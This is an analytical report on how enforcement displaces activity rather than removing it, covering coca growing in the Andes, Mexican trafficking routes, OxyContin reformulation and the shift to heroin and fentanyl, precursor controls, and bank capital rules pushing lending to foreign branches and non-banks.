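Between 1990 and 2000, Peru and Bolivia lost 114,000 hectares of coca and Colombia gained 123,000. If enforcement in Peru and Bolivia caused both changes, L was 108%. In the next decade, enforcement focused mainly on Colombia, where the government sprayed coca fields from the air under Plan Colombia, which the United States helped fund. Colombia lost 101,000 hectares while Peru and Bolivia gained 34,000, which would make L 34%. Both rates assume that enforcement caused all of the changes, which is disputed.

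Since 2010 the area planted with coca has grown on both sides of the table. The total reached a record 385,100 hectares in 2024, according to *Trends in coca cultivation and cocaine manufacture*, from the UN's drugs office (UNODC). Colombia had 261,386 of these, 3.5% more than in 2023 (Murcia and Medina Ariza, 2026, *Por cada hectárea de cebolla cabezona, hay 25,19 sembradas*). Its government accepted that increase only after arguing with the UN over methods for a year (Parada Lugo, 2026, *Colombian government reconciles with the UN, publishes 2024 report on illicit crops*). Peru's national drug agency reported a fall from 89,755 hectares in 2024 to 84,546 in 2025 (CR Hoy, 2026, *Perú reporta nueva caída en cultivos de cocaína*). Bolivia's area rose from 34,000 to 36,400 hectares over the same period, according to UN figures (Confirmado, 2026, *Los cultivos de hoja de coca en Bolivia se incrementaron*).

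The last two changes are very weak evidence of a balloon effect. Bolivia's increase equaled 46% of Peru's decrease, but two national totals can move in opposite directions for one year without one change causing the other.

The area planted with coca is also an imperfect measure of cocaine production. UNODC estimates that the planted area almost tripled between 2014 and 2024, while potential cocaine production more than quadrupled. Each hectare therefore yields at least a third more cocaine than in 2014, an increase that a government counting only hectares will miss.

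### The air bridge between Peru and Colombia

In the 1980s, Colombian traffickers bought coca paste, a crude extract of the leaves, in Peru and Bolivia and flew it home in small planes to refine into cocaine. The United States ran the Air Bridge Denial Program from the late 1980s to 2001 to stop those flights. American radar stations and surveillance aircraft located suspicious planes, and South American air forces shot at them or made them land. The planners expected Peruvian farmers to lose their customers and give up coca, and Colombian laboratories to run short of paste.

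*Squeezing the balloon?* (Friesendorf, 2005) describes what happened after the program intensified in 1995. A pilot charged about $30,000 to carry a load across the border in 1994 and about $180,000 in 1997. In Peru's main growing valley, the price of a kilo of coca leaves fell from $3 to $0.40 between January and September 1995. By the US State Department's estimates, which differ from the UN's, Peru's planted area fell from 115,300 hectares in 1995 to 34,100 in 2000. Over the same years Colombia's rose from 50,900 to 136,200, despite a large American-backed spraying campaign there.

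The price collapse is the best evidence that interdiction mattered. A fungus had also destroyed an estimated 30% of the coca in that valley, but a shortage of leaves should have raised their price. The price fell instead, which suggests that buyers had left.

Buyers also stayed away for reasons other than interdiction. In 1995, police arrested the leaders of the Cali cartel, then the largest Colombian trafficking group. Most of the smaller groups that took over its business had no planes, so they got Colombian farmers to plant coca instead. Guerrillas and paramilitaries were gaining control of the areas where those farmers lived. Raffo López and colleagues add that a crisis in Colombian coffee had left many farmers looking for another crop. Colombian planting had also begun to grow from 37,100 hectares in 1992, before the program's main phase.

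Friesendorf concludes that the program was "necessary, although not sufficient" for the displacement that occurred. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because Friesendorf also accepts that some of the shift would probably have happened anyway, more slowly and less intensively. It is also hard to see how anyone could calculate a displacement rate for the program when even basic facts about it are missing. At a 1994 congressional hearing, figures for the number of trafficking planes shot down over Peru ranged from 0 to 31.

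Air interdiction raised the cost of moving coca paste from Peru to Colombia, so the price fell on the Peruvian side and leaves grown near the Colombian laboratories became the better buy. Colombian farmers could therefore expand without a rise in the US price of cocaine, which was fairly stable in those years. In the simple market formula, by contrast, displacement depends on a higher common price.

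Some traffickers also adapted by sending paste by river or through Brazil, and more Peruvians and Bolivians began to refine cocaine themselves. In Bolivia, finished cocaine rose from 9% of the coca products seized in 1994 to 61% in 1995.

### Spraying along the Ecuadorian border

So much changed at once in the 1990s that national totals can't isolate the effect of enforcement. Mejía, Restrepo and Rozo, in *On the Effects of Enforcement on Illegal Markets*, found a place where enforcement changed for reasons that had little to do with coca. Ecuador had complained that Colombian spray planes were damaging health and crops on its side of the border. At the start of 2006, Colombia promised not to spray within 10 km of the border. It broke the promise at the end of that year and sprayed there during 2007, though less than before. Colombia stopped spraying there completely in 2008, after Ecuador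 sued.

The researchers divided the area into cells of one square kilometer (100 hectares) and used satellite data on coca and GPS records from the spray planes for 2000 to 2010. They first used a regression discontinuity design, comparing cells just inside the 10 km line with cells just outside it. Planes were about 10% more likely to spray a cell outside the line, or about 10 more hectares per cell on average. Cells outside the line had 0.3 fewer hectares of coca, so each extra hectare sprayed removed 0.03 hectares of coca.

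A further estimate used difference-in-differences to compare cells in the protected band with similar cells 10 to 20 km from the border, where spraying continued. The gap was 0.22 hectares of coca per cell, or 0.022 hectares per hectare sprayed.

By the larger estimate of spraying's effect, the government had to spray about 33 more hectares every year to reduce coca growing by one hectare, and by the smaller estimate, about 45. Mejía and colleagues estimate that spraying 33 hectares cost the two governments together about $79,200. They calculate that the United States paid about $1.6 million for each kilogram of cocaine that spraying kept off its retail market, where a kilogram sold for $100,000 to $150,000.

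They call 33 a lower bound because spraying probably displaced some of the coca, and any that moved into the protected band widened the gap without reducing the total. Suppose half of the coca that spraying removed reappeared just inside the protected band. A gap of 0.3 hectares for every 10 sprayed would then combine a fall of 0.2 in the sprayed area with a rise of 0.1 in the protected band. The net reduction would be only 0.1 hectares, so the government would have to spray 100 hectares to remove one. If the same half moved far away instead, the gap would correctly measure the local fall, but the government would still have to spray about 67 hectares to remove one.

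This reasoning assumes that spraying affects unsprayed land only by pushing coca onto it. If farmers in the protected band saw planes spraying nearby and planted less as a precaution, the gap would understate the effect of spraying, and the figure of 33 could be too high. There is some evidence that farmers elsewhere in Colombia did this.

### Drug routes in Mexico

Enforcement can also displace drug traffic. After Felipe Calderón became president of Mexico in December 2006, he sent thousands of troops against the trafficking organizations, and mayors from his National Action Party (PAN) helped. *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (Dell, 2014) compared municipalities where a PAN candidate narrowly won the mayor's office between 2007 and 2010 with those where one narrowly lost. The two groups should be alike on average apart from who won, and Dell found no differences in their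 earlier characteristics or trends in violence.

The crackdowns made the municipalities themselves more violent. A PAN victory led to 27 to 33 more drug-related killings per 100,000 inhabitants a year. Over 90% of this violence was traffickers killing one another, apparently because crackdowns weakened the group in control and rivals tried to take its territory.

To find out where the traffic went, Dell built a model of the road network in which traffickers carry drugs from the producing municipalities to the US border by the cheapest route. In the simplest version, they take the most direct road that avoids any municipality with a narrowly elected PAN mayor. A more elaborate version adds a congestion cost when routes coincide. Each time such a mayor takes office, some routes shift to other municipalities. A town can therefore gain a predicted route because of a close election far away rather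 than anything happening in the town itself.

The predictions matched data that the simple model had not used. When a municipality gained a predicted route, the value of drugs seized there rose by 18%, and the chance of at least one drug-related killing in a given month rose from 4.8% to 6.2%.

Dell could not estimate the share of traffic that the crackdowns displaced, because police seize an unknown fraction of the drugs that pass through a town. That fraction can also change when police turn their attention to murders, as they did in these years. An 18% rise in seizures shows that drugs moved onto the new routes, but it doesn't show how many tonnes moved or how many stopped moving through Mexico. Dell still thinks it unlikely that the campaign produced a large, lasting cut in drug supply.

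Violence rose much less in the places the traffic moved to than where the crackdowns took place. If the target outcome is fewer killings, displacement was the smaller problem, and the policy would have failed even if L had been zero.

### Whether growers move next door

Davalos and Morales (2019), in *Is there a balloon effect?*, tested for local displacement of coca across 1,116 Colombian municipalities from 2001 to 2010. Their model relates the yearly change in a municipality's coca area to the previous year's spraying there and in neighboring municipalities. It controls for lasting differences between municipalities and for nationwide changes in each year.

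Davalos and Morales found the opposite of a balloon effect. One more hectare sprayed reduced coca by 0.08 hectares in the same municipality and by another 0.03 in its neighbors. (They describe these as reductions of 8% and 3%, but the figures are hectares of coca per hectare sprayed.) L is then −0.03/0.08, or about −38%, a spillover benefit like those researchers have found in city policing. The suggested explanation is that growers who see their neighbors lose a crop expect to lose theirs next. Uprooting coca by hand had no detectable effect.

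Natural parks were an exception. After the government allowed spraying inside them in 2005, coca growing increased in the municipalities with parks, and the increase was about six times as large in the municipalities around them. Growers may have left the parks for land nearby. But the model only distinguishes park municipalities before and after 2005, so its estimates would also include the effects of anything else that changed in those places around that time.

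The estimate of 0.08 is nearly three times the larger of the two estimates from the Ecuadorian border. The border region may be different, but planes also tend to spray where coca has recently expanded. Some of that coca would have disappeared without spraying, so the 0.08 may include declines that spraying didn't cause. The border study is less prone to this problem because a diplomatic dispute determined where the planes could fly.

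### Why the country-level study disagrees

Raffo López and colleagues did find a balloon effect between Colombia, Bolivia and Peru for 1990 to 2009. They estimated three linked equations, each explaining one country's coca area partly by the combined area in the other two. A 1% increase in that combined area went with a fall of 1.06% in Colombia, 0.84% in Bolivia and 1.33% in Peru. They conclude that eradication in any one country tends to have no net effect because growing moves to the others.

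The percentages don't support the conclusion that Colombia completely replaced the coca lost in Peru and Bolivia. In 1990, 1% of the coca area in Peru and Bolivia was 1,716 hectares and 1.06% of Colombia's was 425, so Colombia would have replaced about a quarter of the loss. In 2000, the same percentages were 580 and 1,731 hectares, so Colombia's gain would have been about three times the loss. The total area also fell by 30% between 2000 and 2010, which is hard to reconcile with complete replacement.

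A more basic problem is that the equations relate each country's coca to its neighbors' coca, not to enforcement in those countries. If the collapse of the Cali cartel moved planting from Peru to Colombia, it would produce the same negative numbers as a successful crackdown in Peru. About 19 yearly observations per country are very unlikely to be enough to separate these causes.

The two studies share nine years, so the difference in period cannot explain much of their disagreement. It may explain some, because the most dramatic shift between countries happened in the 1990s, before the municipal data begin.

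Most of the disagreement is probably about scale. Spraying can deter growers in the next municipality while cocaine buyers look for leaves hundreds of kilometers away. Davalos and Morales test only for the effect on nearby growers. Their data exclude coca that moved to Peru, and if coca scattered across Colombia, their control for nationwide changes would remove that effect from their estimates. Their maps are consistent with long moves. Coca clustered in the Amazon region in 2001, and by 2010 there were also clusters on the Pacific side and in the north. The Pacific region has since become the center of the industry. Its coca area grew by 14% in 2024, to 121,612 hectares (Murcia 2026, *Cultivos de hoja de coca alcanzaron 261.000 hectáreas*). The national total grew by fewer hectares than the Pacific's, so coca must have declined in the rest of the country.

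Davalos and Morales therefore go too far when they conclude that the balloon effect is not responsible for the failures of the war on drugs. They have good reason to doubt that growers move to neighboring areas, but a forecaster should still expect some movement to distant places where buyers can operate and enforcement is weak.

A forecaster also shouldn't attribute every large swing in coca growing to enforcement. Colombia suspended aerial spraying in 2015, and its coca area grew by 77,000 hectares between 2014 and 2016. Under Plan Colombia, planes had sprayed an average of 128,000 hectares a year. If each hectare sprayed reduced coca by 0.03 hectares, this spraying kept the area about 4,000 hectares lower each year. Even at 0.11 hectares, the combined local and neighboring effect in the municipal study, the reduction would be only about 14,000 hectares. Most of the growth after 2014 must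 have had other causes, unless both studies' estimates are far too low.

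## How drug controls shift users and producers to other drugs

Coca growers and traffickers mostly respond to enforcement by moving. Drug users can also switch to another drug, and chemists to another ingredient. The replacement may be more dangerous, in which case k in the net-harm formula (the harm done by a displaced unit relative to a removed one) is above 1. The best-documented example began with a change to a painkiller.

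### A pill that was harder to crush

OxyContin is a brand of oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, that the American company Purdue Pharma introduced in 1996. Each pill contained a large dose meant to last 12 hours, but anyone who crushed it could take the whole dose at once. In August 2010, Purdue stopped shipping the original pill and began shipping a government-approved version that was hard to crush or dissolve. Patients who swallowed it as prescribed got the same pain relief at the same price, while people who snorted or injected it had to find something else. Purdue was the only legal maker, so no rival could keep supplying the old version, and any displacement had to come mainly from users changing drugs.

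The US death rate from heroin doubled between 2010 and 2013. The new OxyContin pill had replaced the old one in every state at once, so researchers had no unaffected state to use as a comparison when testing whether the change was responsible. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, reasoned that the change should matter most in states where OxyContin misuse had been most common. They measured misuse using a national survey, as the share of people in each state who had taken the drug non-medically in the past year. Averaged over 2004–2009, this share ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. The method is a form of difference-in-differences that compares states with different degrees of exposure instead of a regulated group with an unregulated one.

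Before 2010, states with more OxyContin misuse did not have higher or faster-growing heroin death rates. A gap opened in 2011 and widened over the next two years. For each additional percentage point of OxyContin misuse a state had before the change, misuse fell by 0.8 points afterward, and by 2013 there were 2.5 more heroin deaths a year per 100,000 people. That is very roughly one extra heroin death a year for every 300 people who stopped misusing OxyContin. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict a rise in heroin deaths, which suggests that other opioid policies of those years were not the cause.

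Alpert and colleagues estimate that the heroin death rate would have risen by 21% without the new pill, instead of the actual 101%, so the pill accounts for as much as 80% of the increase. This is an upper estimate because the calculation compares the country with a hypothetical state where nobody misused OxyContin, and no real state was close to that.

*How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) uses a statistical procedure on monthly data to estimate when the trend in heroin deaths changed. The estimate is September 2010, the month after Purdue switched to the reformulated pills. None of the seven other opioids the paper checks had a downturn in shipments that quarter.

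The main rival explanation Evans and colleagues considered was Florida's crackdown on "pill mills", clinics that prescribed and sold opioids on the spot, often to people from other states. Most of the crackdown came in the second half of 2011, too late to have started the rise. They calculate that it could explain at most a quarter of the later increase in the states whose residents used those clinics.

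Other researchers are less convinced that the new pill caused the heroin epidemic. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* describes the evidence as mixed, and cites research in which people were already switching to heroin before 2010. Heroin deaths did rise slightly from 2007. But that slow rise doesn't explain why deaths suddenly accelerated in late 2010, or why they accelerated most where OxyContin misuse had been common.

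### How a smaller number of users can mean as many deaths

The new pill reduced OxyContin misuse, as Purdue intended, with misuse falling by about 40% nationally between 2010 and 2014. But neither study found that it reduced overdose deaths. Alpert and colleagues estimate that extra deaths from heroin and synthetic opioids canceled out any fall in deaths from prescription opioids. Evans and colleagues conclude that the new pill led to one heroin death for each opioid death it prevented.

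The evidence doesn't establish exact one-for-one replacement. In three of the four groups of states that Evans and colleagues compared, combined deaths from heroin and other opioids grew more slowly after August 2010. They grew slightly faster only in the group with both high oxycodone use and an established heroin market. For the country as a whole, the researchers could not reject either one-for-one replacement or a modest net benefit. The difference between the groups makes sense because users can switch to heroin more easily where someone already sells it.

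If replacement was one-for-one in deaths, there was no net reduction in harm, so the displacement rate L multiplied by k was 1. Counted in users, L was probably below 1. Evans and colleagues think the number of people misusing opioids or heroin most likely fell, because only a small minority of painkiller users move to heroin in any given period. If so, k was above 1. If half of the people who gave up OxyContin moved to heroin, k was 2, and if a third did, it was 3.

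Nobody knows the actual share, L. Alpert and colleagues cite a survey of 153 OxyContin users in which 33% had switched to another drug, usually heroin, and only 3% had stopped taking drugs. This doesn't mean L is 33%, because most of the others presumably kept taking OxyContin in some form. The sample was also small and came from treatment programs.

A high k is plausible for heroin. A pharmaceutical pill contains a known dose, but heroin buyers have to guess the strength of each purchase, and new users are probably the worst at guessing. Heroin users also catch diseases such as hepatitis C from shared needles, which a count of overdose deaths leaves out.

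### What the market did next

The main analyses in the two studies end in 2012 and 2013, just as illegal fentanyl, a synthetic opioid about 50 times as strong as heroin, was arriving. Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, repeated the state comparison with data up to 2017. In states with more OxyContin misuse before 2010, synthetic opioid deaths showed no unusual trend until 2013, when they began to rise faster than elsewhere. By 2017, a state one standard deviation higher in pre-2010 misuse had 4.5 more synthetic opioid deaths per 100,000 people.

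Powell and Pacula argue that the new pill sent many customers to illegal dealers, who met the larger demand by stretching heroin with cheap fentanyl. Cocaine deaths also rose in the more exposed states, but almost all of the increase was in deaths that also involved a synthetic opioid. Some of the dead may therefore have been cocaine users who had never taken OxyContin.

They estimate that the reformulation raised the overdose death rate by 1.7 per 100,000 people in 2013, or 14%. By 2017 the increase was 11.6 per 100,000, and the death rate was more than double what they would have expected without the reformulation. Someone evaluating the policy with data only through 2013 would have found little net effect on deaths.

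The 2017 figure is much less certain than the finding about heroin. It relies on the same extrapolation to a state with no misuse, now over seven years, and it implies that overdose deaths would have declined after 2010 if Purdue had kept the old pill. Fentanyl also spread first in the eastern United States, which includes several of the most exposed states, such as Rhode Island, Kentucky and West Virginia. If dealers there would have adopted fentanyl early anyway, the comparison overstates the deaths caused by the new pill. Flat trends before 2013 can't rule this out, because there was very little illegal fentanyl before then.

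Powell and Pacula found no sign by 2017 that fewer people were starting to misuse opioids, which had been one of the hoped-for benefits. In the more exposed states, even the number of people entering opioid treatment for the first time had grown.

### Fentanyl, its ingredients and nitazenes

When a government bans a drug by name, producers can also alter the molecule slightly and sell a version that is still legal. Class-wide scheduling is meant to prevent this by banning every substance that fits a chemical definition. China scheduled the fentanyl family this way in 2019.

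Before the ban, Chinese vendors shipped finished fentanyl and its variants directly to the United States. Liu's written testimony to a congressional hearing, *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis* (2026), describes how Chinese suppliers then moved toward selling precursors, the chemicals from which others make the drug, and Mexican criminal groups made the fentanyl. American deaths from synthetic opioids kept rising until 2023. A displacement rate can't be calculated from these facts, because demand and trafficking were also changing, but there is little sign that the ban reduced the amount of fentanyl reaching users.

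The new trade in precursors was also harder to police. A package of fentanyl is contraband, but many precursors have legitimate uses in medicines, pesticides or plastics, so an inspector has to work out what the buyer intends to make. China has gradually extended its controls. It added seven chemicals, several of them fentanyl ingredients, to its precursor list in September 2024, and two more fentanyl ingredients in July 2025. Liu points out that the evidence of enforcement would be refused export licenses, seizures and prosecutions, not a longer list.

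Nitazenes are synthetic opioids from a different chemical family, so a ban on fentanyl-related substances does not cover them. Some are at least as strong as fentanyl. Zhu, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2026) counted 7,117 reports of nitazenes from American forensic laboratories between 2019 and 2024. Annual reports rose from 43 in 2019 to 1,905 in 2024. Nearly all of that growth came by 2021, and the small rise afterward was not statistically significant.

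The mix of nitazenes in the reports changed more than the total did. Isotonitazene accounted for 98% of the reports in 2019, while two other compounds made up 60% in 2024. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) attributes such changes partly to scheduling. According to its *State and Territory Report on Enduring and Emerging Threats* (2025), suppliers, mainly in China, introduce a new nitazene when regulation makes the current one riskier to produce. The agency had identified 19 nitazenes in five years.

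China responded with a class-wide ban on nitazenes that took effect on July 1, 2025, about six months after a similar British one. By then, according to UNODC's *China* (2025), the UN's monitoring system had recorded its 30th nitazene. The American counts end in 2024, so they can't show whether the Chinese ban worked.

Nitazenes are still a small part of the American market. Since January 2020, the DEA's own laboratories had analyzed 1,048 exhibits containing a nitazene, compared with about 60,000 of fentanyl powder and tablets. The DEA considers nitazenes unlikely to replace fentanyl because they are complicated to make. Most users seem to get them in mixtures. Zhu and colleagues report that 98% of the blood and other biological samples that tested positive for a nitazene also contained another substance, most often fentanyl.

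These figures may understate the problem, because only a laboratory that tests for nitazenes can identify them. Positive biological samples grew by about 45% a year while drug reports were nearly flat, which could mean more exposure or just more testing. Even so, the main response to the 2019 ban was clearly the move into precursors, so a forecaster who watched only for new drugs on the street would have missed most of the response.

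### Cutting off methamphetamine's ingredients

Precursor controls have a longer record with methamphetamine. In mid-1995, the US government shut down suppliers of a chemical that illegal laboratories depended on. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) tracked the results in California. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, treatment admissions by 35%, and methamphetamine use among arrestees by 55%. Property and violent crime didn't fall substantially.

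Few drug enforcement actions have had such a large measured effect, but the price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, hospital and treatment admissions, and arrests had nearly returned to their earlier levels within eighteen months, as producers found other supplies.

A temporary effect still has some value. If the fall in hospital admissions shrank steadily from 50% to nothing over eighteen months, the action prevented about as many admissions as normally occur in four and a half months. That benefit may or may not have justified the cost, but a study that compared only 1994 with 1997 would have missed it.

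States later restricted sales of cold medicines that small laboratories used to make methamphetamine. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) estimates that these laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%, but it found no evidence of a wider change. Larger producers in Mexico were already replacing American ones. *The influence of transformations in supply on methamphetamine initiation* describes how they adopted a production method with different ingredients that let them make a purer drug on a larger scale. By 2010, most of the methamphetamine available in the United States was made this way.

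The number of American methamphetamine laboratories, which the controls target, is a poor guide to the drug's availability. *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization* reports that American production fell by 56% between 2010 and 2015. Fewer laboratories meant fewer fires and less toxic waste in American homes. But in DEA purchases, the price of a pure gram fell from $152 to $66 between 2007 and 2015, while purity rose from 56% to 92%.

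### Why fentanyl deaths have fallen since 2023

The record so far suggests that precursor controls fail within a year or two, but the recent fall in fentanyl deaths may be an exception. In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (*Science*, 2026), Kasey Vangelov, Keith Humphreys, Peter Reuter and three other researchers argue that a major disruption of the illegal trade began in 2023 and may account for a substantial part of the fall. They suggest that Chinese action against precursor suppliers may have caused the disruption.

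There are no sales figures for illegal fentanyl, so the evidence of a shortage is indirect. Deaths began to fall in mid-2023 and were down by more than a third by the end of 2024. Seizures fell by 37%, and the DEA reported declining purity throughout 2024. Users also noticed a shortage. In *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?*, Vangelov and Reuter searched a Reddit forum about fentanyl for the word "drought". It appeared in 18 of 13,682 threads between January 2020 and June 2023, and in 143 of 3,993 threads between July 2023 and October 2024. The share of threads containing the word rose about 27-fold.

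Canada provides the most persuasive evidence. Criminals there make most of the country's fentanyl, so pressure on Mexican cartels should have had little effect on the Canadian supply, but Canadian deaths fell at about the same time. Canadian and Mexican producers both relied on Chinese precursors.

The timing of the shortage fits less well with any particular Chinese rule. Reddit users were complaining of shortages by July 2023. China and the United States didn't formally agree to cooperate until November of that year, and China's next additions to its precursor list came in September 2024. If China started the shortage, it must have done so by enforcing existing rules.

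Inter-American Dialogue's *The Surprising Factors Behind the Decline in the Fentanyl Epidemic* (2026) reviews the other main explanations for the decline. Fentanyl has killed many of its heaviest users, and fewer people in their twenties are taking it up. Tighter control of prescription painkillers may finally be reducing how many people become addicted to opioids. Dealers have mixed fentanyl with sedatives that make users inject less often. Governments have also spent far more on treatment and on naloxone, a medicine that reverses overdoses.

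In an article on EMS1, a news site for ambulance crews, Reuter rejects falling demand as the cause because it should have lowered the price of fentanyl, and the price has not gone down. Critics can reply that a shortage should have raised the price. We would expect a stable price if supply and demand fell together. A shortage alone could also explain it if dealers charged the same for each bag but put less fentanyl in it, which would fit the decline in purity.

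Austin, Timbs and Potter (2026), in *Triangulating Friction Points in the Fentanyl Supply Chain*, agree that supply was disrupted, but attribute a substantial part of the fall in deaths to enforcement against Mexican cartels. They base this on shipping records, seizures and overdose deaths. Their account does not easily explain what happened in Canada. The civil war inside the Sinaloa cartel, another popular explanation, may have prolonged the shortage, but it began only in late 2024, more than a year after deaths started falling.

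Liu calls the supply shock plausible but not settled, and doesn't think the evidence can yet rank the causes. That seems right for China's role. The case for some disruption of supply is stronger, because naloxone and treatment can't explain why users suddenly began to write about droughts in both the forum's quiet and busy periods.

Whatever caused the shortage, users do not seem to have replaced fentanyl with something equally deadly. The figures that Liu cites make it possible to separate overdose deaths that involved a synthetic opioid, nearly always fentanyl, from those that didn't:

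| Year | All overdose deaths | With a synthetic opioid | Without one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 105,007 | 72,776 | 32,231 |
| 2024 | 79,384 | 47,735 | 31,649 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 69,973 | 38,084 | 31,889 |

Synthetic opioid deaths fell by almost 35,000 in two years, while other overdose deaths barely changed. After 2010, by contrast, a rise in heroin deaths offset most or all of the benefit of the new pill. The two-year figures are only a before-and-after comparison, and other overdose deaths might have fallen without the shortage. But a large shift to equally dangerous drugs should be visible in these totals.

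The difference probably lies in what users could switch to. In 2010, people who lost OxyContin could buy heroin, which was cheap, similar in effect and more dangerous. By 2023, fentanyl had largely replaced heroin, and nitazenes were scarce, so no stronger opioid was on sale in comparable amounts. A shortage of precursors also affects every producer who depends on them, whereas reformulating OxyContin removed only one product.

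Fentanyl producers have been slower to adapt than methamphetamine producers were in 1995. Deaths were still falling at the end of 2025, about two and a half years after the shortage seems to have begun. *Study* (Driscoll 2026), a University of Maryland account of the *Science* article, notes that the decline has lasted longer than experts expected, although producers still have access to other chemicals and methods. Jonathan Caulkins, a co-author of the article, told the Inter-American Dialogue that the failure to find another source is "a puzzle". Forecasters have no good way yet to tell whether fentanyl producers are unable to replace the missing precursors or only need more time.

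## How bank capital rules move lending to other lenders

A company that can't get a loan from its bank can ask another lender, which may face looser rules. Economists call it regulatory arbitrage when business moves to a place or legal form with lighter rules but otherwise stays much the same. Bank capital requirements provide one of the best-measured cases, and British data give an unusually clean estimate of L, the displacement rate.

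### Why a capital requirement makes lending dearer

A bank funds its loans partly with deposits and other debt, and partly with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money. When borrowers default, the shareholders lose money first, so depositors are safe as long as the capital lasts. A capital requirement sets a bank's minimum capital as a percentage of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Under the first international agreement, Basel I of 1988, the minimum was 8%, or £8 of capital for every £100 of ordinary business loans.

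Regulators use capital requirements to make each bank less likely to fail and, since the 2008 crisis, also to slow lending booms by raising the requirements in good times. Displacement mainly threatens the second aim, because a bank with more capital is safer even if its former customers borrow elsewhere.

Capital usually costs a bank more than debt, because interest payments reduce its tax bill and investors tend to suspect that a bank selling new shares has problems they can't see. Suppose shareholders want a return of 10% a year and depositors accept 3%. Raising the capital requirement from 10% to 11% replaces £1 of deposits with £1 of capital behind each £100 loan, which costs the bank 7p more a year. That extra cost seems small, and some economists doubt that capital is as expensive as banks suggest. But a bank that doesn't want to raise capital can meet the new requirement by lending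 less. With £10.80 of capital, it can support £100 of loans at a requirement of 10.8%, but only about £91.50 at 11.8%.

### Where else a company can borrow

The nearest alternative may be a foreign bank in the same city. A foreign bank can operate in Britain through a subsidiary, a separate company that British regulators supervise, or through a branch, which is legally part of the parent bank and follows the capital rules of the parent's home country. Borrowers can also go to investment funds, insurers, specialist mortgage companies and other lenders that take no insured deposits and aren't subject to bank capital requirements. Finally, a bank in another country can make the loan without an office in Britain.

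### The British estimate

Under Basel I, most countries applied the same 8% minimum to every bank, but British regulators set a separate requirement for each bank and reviewed it every few years. *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) uses confidential records of these requirements from 1998 to 2007. Its data cover 104 regulated banks, including British subsidiaries of foreign banks, and 173 foreign branches. The requirements averaged 10.8% and ranged from 8% to 23%.

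When setting requirements, the regulator concentrated on banks' organization, systems and reporting. Changes in a bank's loan write-offs, past or future, did not predict changes in its requirement. If the regulator had raised requirements mainly at banks whose loans were going bad, those banks might have cut their lending anyway.

When a bank's capital requirement rose by one percentage point, growth in its lending to non-financial businesses fell by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points over about a year. The banks did not raise noticeably more capital, so they seem to have complied mostly by lending less.

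To see whether foreign branches took over this business, Aiyar and colleagues compared what each lender specialized in. A branch that lends mainly to manufacturers competes with other banks that lend to manufacturers. For each 1% that higher requirements cut from lending by a branch's regulated competitors, the branch lent about 3% more.

L is about 33%, not 300%, because the branches were small. The average regulated bank had £9.5 billion of these loans and the average branch £630 million. Allowing for the number of each, the branches' total lending was about 11% of the regulated banks' total, and 3 × 0.11 is 0.33. If higher requirements remove £100 of lending by regulated banks, foreign branches therefore add about £33, and total lending falls by about £67. Different versions of the statistical model give values of L between about 30% and 36%, and the margin of error is wider than this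 range.

A third is a large share for lenders with only a tenth of the market. In the simple market formula, that share implies that the branches' supply was about five times as responsive to price as borrowers' demand. The branches were already lending to the same industries in Britain, and most of their home regulators required only 8%.

Aiyar and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound because it leaves out loans from abroad and money that companies raise from investors. They expect lending to move mainly to foreign branches, because most lending depends on local knowledge of the borrower, and only very large international firms can easily borrow from lenders who lack it.

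The results are also uncertain because the regulator changed requirements one bank at a time. A bank may cut lending more when only its own requirement rises than when every bank's does. But the researchers found no sign that other regulated banks took over the lost business.

### Branches with a sister company

Some foreign banks had both a subsidiary and a branch in Britain. When the regulator raised the subsidiary's requirement, the group could record the next loan at the branch instead. In a follow-up study, *Identifying Channels of Credit Substitution When Bank Capital Requirements Are Varied*, Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2013) matched branches and subsidiaries that had the same parent.

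In their more precise estimates, a branch responded about twice as strongly to a change at its sister subsidiary as to a similar change at unrelated banks. The group has a customer to keep, and moving a loan between its own books is cheap. It also learns of the new requirement before competitors do, because the regulator doesn't publish it. The follow-up puts total displacement at 38.9%, so for each £100 that regulated banks stop lending, the branches add:

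| Source of the extra lending | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Branches without a sister subsidiary | £19.50 |
| Branches replacing their own sister's loans | £12.50 |
| The same branches replacing other banks' loans | £6.90 |
| Total | £38.90 |

Only about a third of the £39 moved within a banking group, whereas in China's carbon markets production moved between sister firms. If Britain had made each foreign bank choose between a branch and a subsidiary, more than £26 would still have moved. This is one reason regulators have agreed to match some of each other's increases in capital requirements.

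Companies can also raise money by selling bonds or shares. If they had used these to replace bank loans, bond and share sales should have risen in industries whose banks faced higher requirements, but Aiyar and colleagues found no such increase. Banks write detailed contracts and monitor borrowers in a way that bond investors generally don't, so many companies that rely on bank loans would struggle to sell bonds. Companies may be more likely to switch to bonds when all banks are in trouble at once. The follow-up cites research showing that large American firms replaced bank loans with bonds during the 2007–2009 crisis.

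### American corporate loans after Basel III

Neither British study measured lending by non-banks, which has grown enormously in the United States. Irani, Iyer and colleagues (2021), in *The Rise of Shadow Banking*, studied syndicated loans, large loans that several lenders share. Non-banks held about 20% of American syndicated term loans in 1993 and 70% in 2014. ("Shadow bank" is another name for a lender that isn't a bank.)

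The researchers used a government register that records each year who owns each share of a loan. They compared banks that held shares in the same loan, so differences between borrowers could not explain why one bank sold its share and another kept it. Banks with less capital were more likely to sell.

When a bank sells a loan to a non-bank, the rule no longer covers the loan but total lending doesn't fall, so L is 100% for that loan. When the researchers could match one American bank selling a term loan share with one buyer, the buyer was a non-bank about two thirds of the time. But for credit lines, which let a company draw money whenever it needs it, about 92% of the shares went to other banks. Banks are better at providing cash on demand.

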